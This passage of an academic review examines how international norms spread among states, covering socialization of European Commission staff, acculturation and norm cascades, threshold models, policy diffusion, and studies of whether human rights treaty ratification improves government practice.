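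If Deitelhoff is right, persuasion can produce a result that strong states oppose, something Checkel had asked about but not found. Her study also suggests that persuasion is possible in a large negotiation if someone creates better settings for it there. This partly supports Checkel, because these settings have some of the features he thinks necessary. Still, we can't tell from the 120 votes for the court why governments cast them. Some may have voted for it because their neighbours did, or because they did not expect it ever to investigate them.

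### Whether international organizations change the people who work in them

If persuasion needs close and repeated contact, it should be easiest to find among people who spend their careers in an international organization. However, selection can look like persuasion. People who believe in European integration are more likely to apply to the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, and the Commission may prefer to hire them. Its staff could then be more pro-European than the public even if the job had changed no one's mind.

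Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, surveyed the Commission's top permanent officials in 1996, when 105 of 204 replied, and in 2002, when 93 of 230 did. She asked whether the member states should remain the central pillars of the Union and whether the Commission should become its government. She combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more support for authority above the state.

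On average, 65 per cent of the Commission officials favoured European decisions across thirteen policy areas, compared with 56 per cent of national elites and 53 per cent of the public. But the officials' length of service explained little of their support. Each additional year went with a rise in support of 0.014 points, which was not statistically significant. At that rate, an official who started neutral would need 71 years to become mildly supportive.

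National background mattered much more. With other factors held constant, officials from the most federal countries scored about 5.7 and those from the most centralized about 3.8. Hooghe suggests that people who grow up with divided authority at home find it easier to accept in Europe. Years spent in a national civil service seemed to make officials slightly less accepting of it.

The exception was a group of 78 officials who had joined before they were 30. Among them, each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, a rate at which a neutral recruit would take about thirteen years to become mildly supportive. This fits Checkel's view that people with few prior beliefs are easier to persuade. The theory would also predict that officials change fastest in their first years, but Hooghe found no evidence of this for officials of any age. New arrivals told her they spent that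 time trying to understand how the organisation worked.

Hooghe tested directly for selection. Only about a quarter of the officials said they had joined because of European ideals, while 39 per cent mentioned their careers. Officials promoted under Jacques Delors, a Commission president who sought supporters of integration, were not significantly more pro-European than the rest. She concludes that selection had a limited effect. Her evidence is rather thin, since a person can join for career reasons and also believe in European ideals. She acknowledges that a proper test would compare the officials with people who never applied and people the Commission rejected.

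More seriously, Hooghe compared officials with different lengths of service rather than following the same officials through their careers. Long-serving staff may differ from recent recruits because they belong to another generation, or because colleagues who disliked the Commission had left. Such departures could also affect the result for officials who joined young, since those with decades of service are the ones who chose to stay.

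Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues, in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, tried to solve this by following the same individuals over time. They took two anonymous surveys of Commission staff, from 2008 and 2014, and looked for people who gave the same age, sex, nationality, education, department and year of entry in both, which produced 165 matches. They measured attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5, using nearly the same two statements as Hooghe.

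Overall, the 165 officials had moved very slightly towards a more European position. The researchers reasoned that socialization depends on stable surroundings and that an unexpected reorganization should interrupt it, so they compared departments that the Commission had reorganized in 2010 and 2011 with those it had left alone. Support rose by 0.16 points in the departments left alone and fell by 0.16 in the reorganized ones. Neither change was significant in a simple before-and-after comparison, but the difference between them was. This difference was concentrated among women and people who had joined after the age of 30.

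Murdoch and colleagues conclude, against Hooghe, that international institutions do shape the values of their staff, but their challenge to her is not very strong. Only about a quarter of the matched officials worked in reorganized departments, and many staff there saw the break-up of their departments as hostile. Their survey answers about whether the Commission's leaders should govern Europe may simply reflect annoyance with those leaders. Murdoch and colleagues also note that unhappy officials may have been more likely to answer the second survey, which would exaggerate the effect. They do not claim to have shown persuasion, and suspect that role playing or copying was more important.

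A larger survey supports a middle position. Connolly and Kassim, in *'Supranationalism' in Question*, analysed replies from 5,545 Commission employees of all grades in 2014. Staff from the most and least federal countries differed by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a supranational European state. Those with the longest and shortest service differed by 1.72 points. They take this as evidence that both national background and work in the Commission matter. But they also report that recent recruits were more likely to favour a supranational Europe, the opposite of what we would expect if long service had persuaded people.

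Connolly and Kassim's evidence on temporary and contract staff is more suggestive. These employees were less likely than permanent policy officers to have joined out of commitment to Europe, but more likely to say that their role was above all to work for the Union's interests. Connolly and Kassim think the job had influenced the staff. But the statement about their role came almost word for word from the staff regulations, so agreeing with it may show only that they knew what the job required.

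The national ambassadors to the European Union are a different case, because their governments pay them to defend national interests. They and their deputies meet every week in the Committee of Permanent Representatives (COREPER) to prepare decisions for ministers. The meetings are confidential, and experts from the national capitals may not attend. Members stay about five years on average. Some joke that the job makes them unpopular at home. Dietrich von Kyaw, Germany's ambassador from 1993 to 1999, claimed that people in Germany called him the "permanent traitor", a pun on the German for "permanent representative".

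Lewis interviewed members of the committee and asked whether their conduct went beyond ordinary diplomacy, in which any sensible negotiator gives way on small matters in the hope of getting something back. He looked for restraint that this could not explain, such as a delegate with a veto who dropped a demand because it had failed to convince the others. He also looked for ambassadors who accepted another country's argument and then tried to win over their own government, at some risk to themselves. He concludes that both self-interest and shared norms guide the committee. Its members feel responsible for reaching agreement as well as for defending their country's position, though they do not transfer their loyalty to Europe.

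Some of Lewis's evidence for this has a simpler explanation. One ambassador told him about presenting arguments that a finance minister needed on record, knowing they were unrealistic, and dropping them when nobody agreed. The ambassador had never believed the arguments, so dropping them involved no persuasion. Lewis also reports that the group sometimes fakes outrage or makes a delegation look isolated to help the delegation's ambassador get new instructions from the capital. The government then gives way to social pressure, whatever the ambassador believes.

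If these experienced diplomats do change their minds, then persuasion does not require inexperience, and frequent private contact may substitute for it. But selection is a problem here too. Murdoch and colleagues list Lewis's study among those that did not follow the same people over time, so it is difficult to know whether ambassadors learn to compromise in Brussels or governments send people who are already good at it.

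## Acculturation through imitation, identification and status

Acculturation explains why a government might give way when its delegation looks isolated in Brussels. Goodman and Jinks use the term to cover mimicry, identification, prestige and the pursuit of status. An official who responds to one of these may be indifferent to another.

### Copying, identifying and seeking approval

A government may copy another's rules because it does not know what else to do. If a newly independent state needs a customs code within six months and has nobody who has written one, it may copy the code of a neighbour that seems to manage well.

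Identification starts from an official's idea of what kind of state they serve. Finnemore and Sikkink borrow the political scientist James Fearon's formula for social norms: "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". With "European states" in place of "good people", the formula fits an official who rejects the death penalty because European states do not have it.

A government may also want praise or fear blame. If so, Finnemore and Sikkink expect the states least secure about their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly. They cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was unsure of its position as a political leader. The comparison is suggestive at best, since Germany received far more asylum seekers than Japan in the 1990s, which could explain its reluctance equally well. They also cite Dana Eyre and Mark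 Suchman, who argue that developing states may buy advanced weapons for status rather than for use in war, which suggests that concern for standing can spread weapons as well as humanitarian norms.

Outsiders praise and blame what they can see, so a new law or ministry may satisfy them even if little changes in practice. An official who identifies with a group of countries feels pressure not to be the exception even when no one is watching, but that does not guarantee reform either. The official can instead decide that the country is a special case or never really belonged to the group.

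Finnemore and Sikkink draw on psychological experiments for two kinds of pressure to conform. In some experiments, people said things that were objectively wrong to avoid disagreeing with a group. This looks like fear of standing out, because the right answer was in plain view. When the facts were ambiguous, people relied on the group even more, which is closer to copying under uncertainty. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that generalizing from individuals to states is difficult.

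### How the pressure reaches a government

This pressure has to work through people. Campaigners often criticize leaders by name, which gives those leaders a personal reason to care. For lower-ranking officials, the reference group may be their profession rather than other governments. Finnemore and Sikkink describe Peter Haas's study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Professional training can also block a norm. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

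Norms also spread through interest groups. *World Society and the Nation-State* (Meyer, Boli and colleagues, 1997) describes how general pressure in favour of environmentalism led many states to set up environmental protection agencies. The agencies then fostered engineering firms, activist groups and planning bodies, which had reasons to want the policy to continue. Where a government had done nothing, cities, schools and even scout troops were likely to take up environmentalism and call for national action.

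The public matters because citizens judge their government partly by comparing it with others. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that disapproval abroad can therefore weaken a government's claim to obedience at home, and they expect governments to be most receptive to international norms during domestic turmoil. They think this partly explains the regime changes in South Africa, Latin America and southern Europe. South Africa was also under economic sanctions, which makes the effect of disapproval there hard to isolate. The argument also depends on citizens respecting the foreign critics.

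### World society and the resemblance of states

The broadest evidence for acculturation comes from sociologists who study "world society", the organizations, professions and shared ideas that extend beyond any one state. Meyer and colleagues ask readers to imagine that explorers discover an unknown society on an island. They claim that one could predict, without knowing its history or traditions, that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a constitution, a census, economic statistics, schools and a seat at the United Nations. The prediction would be imprecise, but the range of likely outcomes would be narrow.

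More than 130 new states have formed since 1945, and they have consistently declared that they follow the standard model of a state. Poor countries have set up national airlines that needed heavy subsidies and planning agencies that wrote unrealistic five-year plans. If each state designed its institutions to meet its own needs, we would expect much more variety.

Women's enrolment in higher education is one of Meyer and colleagues' better tests, because other theories make definite predictions about it. Enrolment should have risen faster in developed economies if demand for skilled workers drove it, and in Western but not Islamic countries if local culture did. It rose rapidly everywhere at about the same time, and they conclude that only common world forces can explain this. That seems right, but a common force need not be a cultural model. Falling birth rates and the growth of secondary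 schooling also affected many countries in the same decades.

Their smaller but more telling example is the division of school years. In the 1950s UNESCO's statisticians needed comparable figures on enrolment, so they reported them for six years of primary school followed by two secondary stages of three years each. Over the following decades many countries reorganized their schools on this pattern, generally without investigating whether it suited them. The statisticians had not recommended the pattern as good for children, so they had given countries no argument to be persuaded by. Countries could also have copied the pattern from elsewhere, since some American school districts already used it and Japan adopted it in 1947 under American occupation.

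The theory has trouble with resistance. Meyer and colleagues discuss nationalist and religious movements that reject world culture, and point out that they still want mass schooling, modern health care and a strong nation. They conclude that, on balance, such movements make states more alike. That may be right, but it is open to the same objection as Goodman and Jinks's reading of Fitzmaurice, because resistance counts in the theory's favour as much as conformity does.

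### UNESCO and the national science councils

A study of a single institution can compare adoption with need more directly. In *International organizations as teachers of norms*, Finnemore (1993) studied the spread of science policy bureaucracies, the state bodies that plan and coordinate a country's research. She identified them from directories UNESCO published between 1966 and 1990, with some refinements to UNESCO's definitions.

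Finnemore found that the pattern of adoption did not correlate with how many scientists a country employed, what share of its income it spent on research, how rich it was or how much it spent on defence. She looked at these indicators because the usual explanation was that countries created such bodies out of need, when they had enough science to coordinate, had reached a certain economic level or faced military threats.

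The Congo created its national research council in 1963, when it reported nine scientists working in research and development. It spent 0.11 per cent of GDP on research, and income per head was $253. Cameroon followed in 1965, with eighty scientists and research spending of 0.16 per cent of GDP. Both countries spent little more than 2 per cent of national income on defence.

Finnemore attributes the spread to UNESCO, which in the 1960s began to promote the idea that every state should direct its own science. It held regional conferences, sent advisers, and ran missions to establish science bodies in at least fifteen countries, including Algeria and Zambia. In 1961 Yvan de Hemptinne, a UNESCO official, reported on science in Lebanon and proposed an elaborate three-tier coordinating body. UNESCO's director-general and another official made him simplify it. A Lebanese commission drafted its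 own bill that November. UNESCO sent comments, and by February 1962 de Hemptinne's office had combined the commission's draft with his. His legislation guaranteed the council at least 1 per cent of the state budget.

Even where countries wrote the law themselves, nearly all the drafts cited a UNESCO conference as their impetus, and most followed its recommendations. Finnemore acknowledges that relying on UNESCO's archives in Paris could exaggerate UNESCO's role, and she would have preferred to use national archives in several regions as well.

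Her test is good evidence against local need, but it does not show which kind of outside influence was at work. UNESCO offered free expert help, a modest material reward. Its staff also gave reasons, which seem to have mattered. Meyer and colleagues report that UNESCO's efforts to promote national science policy failed to spread until people had linked science to national development. If governments had only wanted to look modern, it is not obvious why they needed that link. Sociologists of world society could answer that states had taken the goal of development itself from the common model, so science became something a proper state does only once it served that goal. The Congo's nine scientists did not need a national council to coordinate them, so simple persuasion is a poor explanation there at least. This objection is weaker for Lebanon, whose commission took an active part in the design.

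### Norm cascades

The evidence so far concerns why states resemble one another. Finnemore and Sikkink also try to explain when states adopt the same norms, and they divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, the norm reaches a tipping point and other governments quickly follow. Finnemore and Sikkink call this second stage a norm cascade, a term they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The last stage is internalization, but many norms never reach the tipping point.

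Their main example is women's suffrage, drawn from research by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. After the Seneca Falls Conference on women's rights in 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, but some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but afterwards countries did so even without such pressure.

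The change in which states adopted women's suffrage is more informative than the change in speed, because a persuasive campaign could also speed up adoption. Adoption without a domestic campaign suggests that people had come to expect states to give women the vote. But those twenty years included the Second World War, after which several countries rebuilt their political systems. Japanese women, for example, gained the vote in 1945 under American occupation, when material pressure was also present.

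Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. They concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when they will. Because researchers can identify a tipping point only after the cascade, the concept is of limited use to campaigners.

The number of adopters also matters less if some states count for more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. For instance, a ban on a weapon needs support from some of the states that make the weapon. Finnemore and Sikkink say Britain and France were essential to the near-universal acceptance of the first Geneva Convention in Europe. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. But cascades do not require every powerful state. Using the treaties on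 landmines and cluster munitions as evidence, Petrova argues that great-power opposition can even help a norm spread.

States and organizations work hard to bring about a cascade, so Finnemore and Sikkink reject comparing it to a contagious disease. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross publicized violations and helped governments teach the rules to their soldiers. Governments also back up their praise and criticism with material rewards and sanctions. A cascade in this sense therefore combines several mechanisms, though acculturation accounts for most of its speed.

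### A threshold model with ten states

Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* helps explain why some cascades succeed and others stall. In the model, each member of a group has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that member does.

If ten states have thresholds from 0 to 9, the state with a threshold of 0 adopts the norm on its own. Its adoption is enough for the state with a threshold of 1, and two adopters are enough for the next. This continues until nine states have adopted the norm and the last one joins them.

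If the second state's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first state adopts, because each of the others needs at least two adopters before it will follow. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of adopters falls from ten to one.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition. For a cascade to reach all *N* members of a group, the following must hold at every level of adoption *L* from 0 to *N* − 1:

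number of members with a threshold of *L* or less > *L*

In the second example the condition fails at *L* = 1, because only one state has a threshold of 1 or less. It would also fail if all ten states had a threshold of 1. No state would start, even though they would be far keener on average than the states in the first example.

So we can't infer what governments think of a norm from how many have adopted it. The nine holdouts in the second example are almost as willing to adopt it as the nine followers in the first. If a donor paid any one of the holdouts to adopt, the total would rise to two and the other eight would follow without payment. The two states with a threshold of 2 would probably accept the smallest payment, because they are already closest to adopting.

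Real governments do not follow such exact rules. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed threshold with a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

Here *T* is the member's threshold and *L* the current level of adoption, both as percentages of the group, and a lower *m* means more randomness. They also allowed members to drop out after adopting. In the stalled example, a state has a threshold of 20 per cent, but adoption is only at 10 per cent. With *m* at 0.2, one of the values they used, its chance of adopting in any round is about 12 per cent. Two states are in that position, so one of them may well adopt soon and restart the cascade. In their simulations, a little randomness removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so it would be weaker among ten states than among a hundred.

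The model treats all adopters as equal, which conflicts with the idea of critical states. In its simplest form, it also assumes that every state watches every other. Granovetter showed that the pattern of ties within a group can change the result. For example, a government that looks only to its own region might never respond to a cascade elsewhere.

### Learning, competition and pressure from the powerful

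A cascade is not in itself evidence of acculturation, because a state's threshold can come from something other than a wish to conform. Granovetter defined a threshold as the point at which the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs, and a state might wait for others simply because a shared technical standard is worth more when many use it.

Political scientists study these alternatives as explanations of policy diffusion, in which one government's choice affects another's. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* notes that scholars agree diffusion results from interdependence. If twenty governments separately decide to subsidize insulation because oil prices rise, their policies converge without diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, in their *Introduction* to a collection on the spread of liberal policies, distinguish coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Emulation is the closest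 to acculturation but a little broader, because *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, by the same three scholars, traces policy norms partly to communities of experts, who may persuade governments as well as give them something to copy.

| Explanation | Whose choices matter | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from results | States that have already tried the policy | Adoption rises after successes and falls after failures |
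| Economic competition | Rivals for the same investors or export markets | A state follows its rivals, mainly on policies that affect costs or returns |
| Pressure by the powerful | Lenders, donors and strong states | Adoption follows threats or offers, and is most common among dependent states |
| Acculturation | Peers and admired states | A state follows its peers whatever their results and whatever its own needs |

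Researchers can separate some of these explanations by asking which countries a government follows. Suppose a country shares a language and a regional organization with one neighbour but competes for textile orders with a country on another continent. If it cuts business taxes after the distant competitor does, competition is the more likely reason. If it copies its neighbour's new ministry for women, competition explains very little.

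Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons conclude a book of such studies by reporting strong support for both competition and emulation. Competition mattered most for taxation, investor protection and rules on moving capital, where investors could connect a policy directly to their returns. The effects of other policies, such as privatization, were less clear, even though economists agreed in supporting them. The evidence for fully rational learning was weak, because governments lack the information and skill at inference that it would require.

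A finance minister who sees that two of three neighbours are growing and copies their policy has learned something, however crudely. The same behaviour could also count as copying under uncertainty. The best way to tell which it was is to see how the minister responds if those neighbours' economies falter. A minister who was learning should lose interest in the policy, while one who wanted to resemble the neighbours has less reason to.

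Pressure by the powerful is harder to rule out, because states often benefit from conforming. *The World Polity and Political Culture* points out that foreign aid, loans and credit may flow quickly to developing countries that adopt the accepted models. A state that creates a ministry of planning might therefore be imitating other states or trying to impress a lender. Women's suffrage, which Goodman and Jinks cited in their reply to Alvarez, is more useful evidence because weaker states adopted it first. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain.

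## Effects of status pressure on formal commitments and actual practice

When a government gives women the vote, its practice changes almost as soon as its law, and anyone can see whether women are voting. But a government can ratify a treaty against torture and win approval without changing how its police treat detainees. Sociologists call a lasting gap between formal commitments and practice "decoupling". Meyer and colleagues expected it to be common, since a state that copies an institution to look modern has no particular reason to make it work.

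If status pressure produces only decoupling, in which states make formal commitments without changing their practice, then acculturation explains why treaties spread but has little effect on how governments treat people. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing countries that ratified human rights treaties with countries that did not.

### Ratification and repression

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) assembled data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament. In a simple comparison, countries that had ratified treaties had slightly better records. On a torture scale from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant), countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 and the others 2.76. The gap was wider for an optional article that lets other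 states file complaints. Countries that had accepted it averaged 2.06, and those that had not averaged 2.85. For several regional treaties, though, the countries that had ratified had worse records. Members of the Organization of American States that had ratified its torture convention averaged 3.26, and those that had not averaged 2.96.

Governments with terrible records still joined the Genocide Convention. Counting each country once for every year, 47 per cent of those near the top of Hathaway's scale of killing had ratified it, compared with about half of those with no recorded genocide.

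Members may have better average ratings simply because rich, peaceful democracies are more likely to join. Hathaway therefore controlled for each country's income, level of democracy, wars, population and previous rating, and tested whether the years since ratification were associated with better or worse ratings. She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practice. Most showed no significant relationship, and several were associated with worse practice. Her statistical method suits ranked scores, but its coefficients do not translate directly into an amount of torture, so her main results show the direction of each relationship but not its size.

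The negative results are rather fragile. The Genocide Convention result was significant only when Hathaway controlled for fixed differences between countries, and the Torture Convention result only when she did not. The torture result therefore depends on comparisons between countries, and it could arise because governments that tortured more were more willing to sign. Hathaway accepts this possibility, and also that monitors may know more about treaty members. Full democracies did better than expected after ratifying some treaties, including the Genocide Convention, but worse after ratifying the Torture Convention. Most of the encouraging results disappeared when she included less complete democracies.

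Hathaway argues that ratification both creates a legal obligation and tells other governments where the state stands. If those governments reward ratification but seldom check the state's conduct, the state can ratify instead of reforming, and ratification then relieves the pressure for reform. Hathaway contrasts this with an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions, where compliance is easy to check. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that accepting that rule did change what governments did. On this account, status pressure improves the things that other governments can see.

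Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found that states that had ratified more of six core UN human rights treaties had worse repression scores, after controlling for income, trade, democracy, population and past repression. They studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and scored each on political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, mainly using the US State Department's annual reports. When they tested each treaty separately, all six were associated with worse scores, and five of these associations were statistically significant.

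Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also converted their estimates into probabilities for an otherwise average state. The table gives the chance of "widespread" repression, the middle of their five levels, where political imprisonment is extensive and political murder may be common.

| Links to international NGOs | Democracy, no treaties | Democracy, six treaties | Autocracy, no treaties | Autocracy, six treaties |
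|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 33% | 32% | 46% |
| Average | 18% | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| Strong | 14% | 26% | 24% | 37% |

They call this pattern "radical decoupling", meaning that practice moves in the opposite direction to the commitment. Guatemala, one of their examples, ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and all six by 1992, but reported abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. They argue that ratifying gives a government legitimacy and makes it harder for other states to press for more, while the treaty bodies have no power to stop later abuses. They concede that they cannot tell whether ratification encouraged repression or failed to halt repression that was already getting worse.

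The table's rows show Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's more hopeful finding, that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organizations repressed less, whether or not they had ratified human rights treaties. They argue that the treaties gave human rights ideas a legitimacy that activists could use against any government, so even empty promises had some effect. The measure is crude because it counts memberships in organizations of every kind. Falling repression may also explain the memberships, since a government that is easing its grip on society will probably let its citizens join more organizations. In their estimates, links to these organizations do not fully offset the higher repression associated with ratification. An autocracy with six treaties and strong links still had a 37 per cent chance of widespread repression, compared with 32 per cent for one with neither.

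In their robustness checks, which deserved more attention than they gave them, adding an indicator for the years after the Cold War cut the treaty coefficient from −0.069 to −0.043. Controlling for year-to-year changes common to all countries reduced it to −0.034, and it was no longer significant. The effect of links to NGOs held up in both checks. Much of the apparent harm done by treaties was therefore due to timing, since ratifications had accumulated over the same years in which the scores got worse.

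### Stricter reports and hidden improvement

The scores may have worsened because the people writing the reports became stricter. A government whose conduct never changed would then get a worse score. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, points out that the usual measures of repression come from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the State Department, and argues that both now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. Amnesty began by documenting political prisoners, and it did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although Guatemalan agents had been making opponents disappear since the 1960s. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights announced that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had earlier called inhuman and degrading treatment.

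To separate conduct from reporting, Fariss needed records that do not drift in this way. He used five datasets on political executions, genocide and other mass killing, which researchers revise as they learn more about past events. He combined these with eight scores taken from the annual reports and treated all thirteen as imperfect signs of one hidden quantity, a country's real respect for physical integrity. For a score taken from the reports, the probability that country *i* lands in category *k* in year *t* is

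*P* = *F*(*α*<sub>*t*,*k*</sub> − *βθ*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>) − *F*(*α*<sub>*t*,*k*−1</sub> − *βθ*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>)

Here *θ* is the country's actual respect for rights, *β* measures how closely the score tracks it, and *F* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The *α*s are the cut points between adjacent categories. Earlier measures in effect used the same cut points every year. Fariss let them vary from year to year for the report-based scores but kept them fixed for the data on killing.

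Suppose *β* is 1 and a country's *θ* stays at 1. If the cut point for the worst torture score is −1, the country has about a 12 per cent chance of getting that score. If monitors become stricter and the cut point rises to 1, the chance rises to 50 per cent, even though the police are behaving as before.

Average respect for rights hardly changes over the decades if the cut points are fixed, but if they move, it falls until the late 1970s and then improves. The model with moving cut points fits the data far better. Fariss then used each set of estimates to compare members of the Torture Convention with other states. The estimates from fixed cut points reproduced the familiar negative relationship between membership and respect for rights, while those from moving cut points gave a positive one. The difference between the two was clear (*p* < 0.004), but the positive coefficient was only marginally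 distinguishable from zero (*p* < 0.098). In *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, Fariss (2017) later reported that respect for rights was positively related to ratifying human rights treaties across a variety of measures and models.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had a similar worry, so they drew fifteen countries at random and compared the State Department's sections on torture from three years before each country ratified the Torture Convention, the year of ratification, and three years after. They saw no systematic increase in reporting, but their own word counts suggest there was one. In the fourteen countries that had ratified, the average section grew from about 256 words at the first date to about 551 at the last, and it grew in eleven of them. The section also grew in all eight countries whose repression score was the same at both dates. Ratification need not have caused this growth,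 since one would expect it if the reports were becoming more thorough everywhere, as Fariss believes.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov dispute the correction, questioning whether the standard has changed and whether mass killing belongs on the same scale as other abuses. The second doubt matters more, because the correction uses the data on killing as its reference point. If governments have given up massacres since the 1970s but still beat prisoners, the model could misclassify a real difference between two kinds of abuse as a change in the reports. The 2014 results provide some evidence for this reading. One of the torture measures, drawn from Amnesty's documents for 1995 to 2005, showed no drift, although Fariss suggests that the period was too short or that those documents differ from the annual reports. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, stands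 by the original conclusion.

The correction does not affect Hathaway's finding that governments committing genocide joined the Genocide Convention about as often as others, because her genocide ratings came from estimates of killing rather than from the annual reports. Fariss does not claim that the Torture Convention reduced torture. The models were not designed to identify causes, and governments that respect rights may be more likely to ratify. The correction does undermine the idea that ratification makes repression worse. Ordinary decoupling is well documented, but the radical kind is probably due in good part to how monitors assessed abuses.

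### How a shallow commitment might deepen

Decoupling is an awkward finding for anyone who wants to build treaties around acculturation. In *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, Goodman and Jinks (2008) addressed the objection that acculturation might make non-compliance permanent by letting governments become comfortable pretending to comply. They accepted that much of the evidence for acculturation is also evidence of lasting decoupling, but argued that a shallow commitment often helps bring about deeper reform later. Mushkat (2009) replied under the same title, describing the article as mainly an elaborate response to critics rather than a further step in building the theory, and Jinks and Goodman (2009) published a rejoinder.

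A government that signs a treaty without meaning to keep it will change its conduct only if something later pushes it to, and the best-documented candidate is pressure from domestic activists. In 1975 the Soviet bloc governments signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included human rights promises they had little intention of keeping. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite Daniel Thomas's study, which found that dissidents used the promises to put pressure on those governments and helped bring about political change. Hathaway also allows that a treaty may help in the long run by giving activists a public commitment to point to.

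Simmons made the fullest case for this view in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), finding that states that ratify a treaty tend to move toward what it requires. The effects were strongest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Citizens of stable democracies usually have other ways to defend their rights, and citizens of stable autocracies have little chance to organize. People in the countries in between have both a reason to use a treaty and some prospect of success.

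Simmons's argument has little to do with foreign opinion. *Ersatz Treaties* (Swaine, 2012) recounts her view that other governments have every incentive to overlook abuses, so the "real politics of change is likely to occur at the domestic level". A treaty can put a subject on the agenda of a government that would not otherwise have considered it, since no single state controls when a treaty appears or what it contains. Lawyers and judges can rely on the treaty in court. It can also encourage people to claim rights, by committing the government in advance and by attracting supporters and money to their cause.

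Simmons's account is useful to Goodman and Jinks because it applies even if a government never intended to comply with a treaty when it signed it. A state could ratify a treaty to avoid standing out and, ten years later, lose a case under that treaty in its own courts.

Swaine is less sure that the treaty itself causes the change. A new constitution, or a bill of rights copied from another country, could also change the agenda and give judges something to enforce, and judges generally know domestic law better than treaties. Swaine expects a treaty to shift the agenda only when it requires something moderately new. A treaty that matches what the government already planned adds nothing, and nobody will take up one that is too far from local politics. Simmons's data were also too coarse to separate the effect of ratification from that of constitutional changes made at about the same time.

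Signing a treaty can also reduce the pressure to ratify it. The United States signed the Genocide Convention and then took about forty years to ratify it. Swaine suspects that signing brought enough of the international benefits to weaken the push for ratification. Hathaway makes a similar argument about the next stage, where ratifying a treaty can reduce the pressure to comply with it.

The evidence for these routes is uneven. Case studies and the statistical results on links to NGOs support the route through activists. Hillebrecht found that governments obeyed regional human rights courts more often where domestic institutions constrained the executive, which gives some support to the route through courts but also means that it is weakest where abuse is likely to be worst. It is harder to find evidence that treaties reorder a government's priorities when a comparable domestic reform would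 not. The idea that leaders come to believe what they first said for show has the least support, for the reasons Checkel gave.

If shallow commitments generally deepened, countries would behave better the longer they had belonged to a treaty. Hathaway measured years since ratification to test this and found no such pattern. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, who also measured time since ratification when they examined the six treaties separately, found that longer membership was associated with worse behavior. Both results are weaker evidence against deepening than they appear, because years since ratification increase with calendar time, which makes the measure especially vulnerable to the drift that Fariss described.

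*Justice Lost* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2007) looked only at repressive states and found that treaties mostly had no effect on the most violent of them, even long after they had joined. This broadly fits Simmons's account, because in such countries the activists who might quote the treaty are in prison or abroad.

### Ratings and public criticism

Ratification studies test the effect of status pressure only indirectly, because a state may join a treaty for many reasons. Ratings and public criticism provide a more direct test, because they are intended to make a government look bad and researchers can observe what it does afterward.

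Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that sorts governments into tiers by their efforts against human trafficking. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *Politics by Number* (2015) that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when they were on its "watch list", just above the bottom tier. They attribute much of this to the social pressure created by public grades, which let journalists, opposition politicians and neighbouring governments compare countries easily. Campaigners have since used public grades on other subjects, including the safety practices of AI companies.

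US grades on trafficking exert material as well as social pressure, because a country in the bottom tier can lose some American aid. A government on the watch list has not yet lost any aid but may have that risk in mind. The early reports also concentrated on countries where the State Department knew of substantial trafficking, and some of those countries would have had more reason to legislate even without being graded.

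Criminalization is also a change in the law, which the State Department can easily observe and credit. Hathaway would expect a government to take this kind of step to relieve pressure, since a government that wants a better grade has an incentive to work on whatever the department counts. Criminalization may still matter a great deal, because prosecutors cannot charge anyone under a law that does not exist, but a rise in the number of statutes does not show that fewer people were trafficked.

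Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) examined conduct as well as law in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. It compared governments' behaviour before and after NGOs, the news media and UN bodies publicized their abuses, a practice known as naming and shaming. Governments often improved political rights after criticism, but they rarely reduced killing and torture, which sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. Governments may find it easier to change an election law than to control every police station and militia. Some may also use violence to cancel out the reforms they make under pressure, for instance by allowing an election and then terrorizing the people likely to win it.

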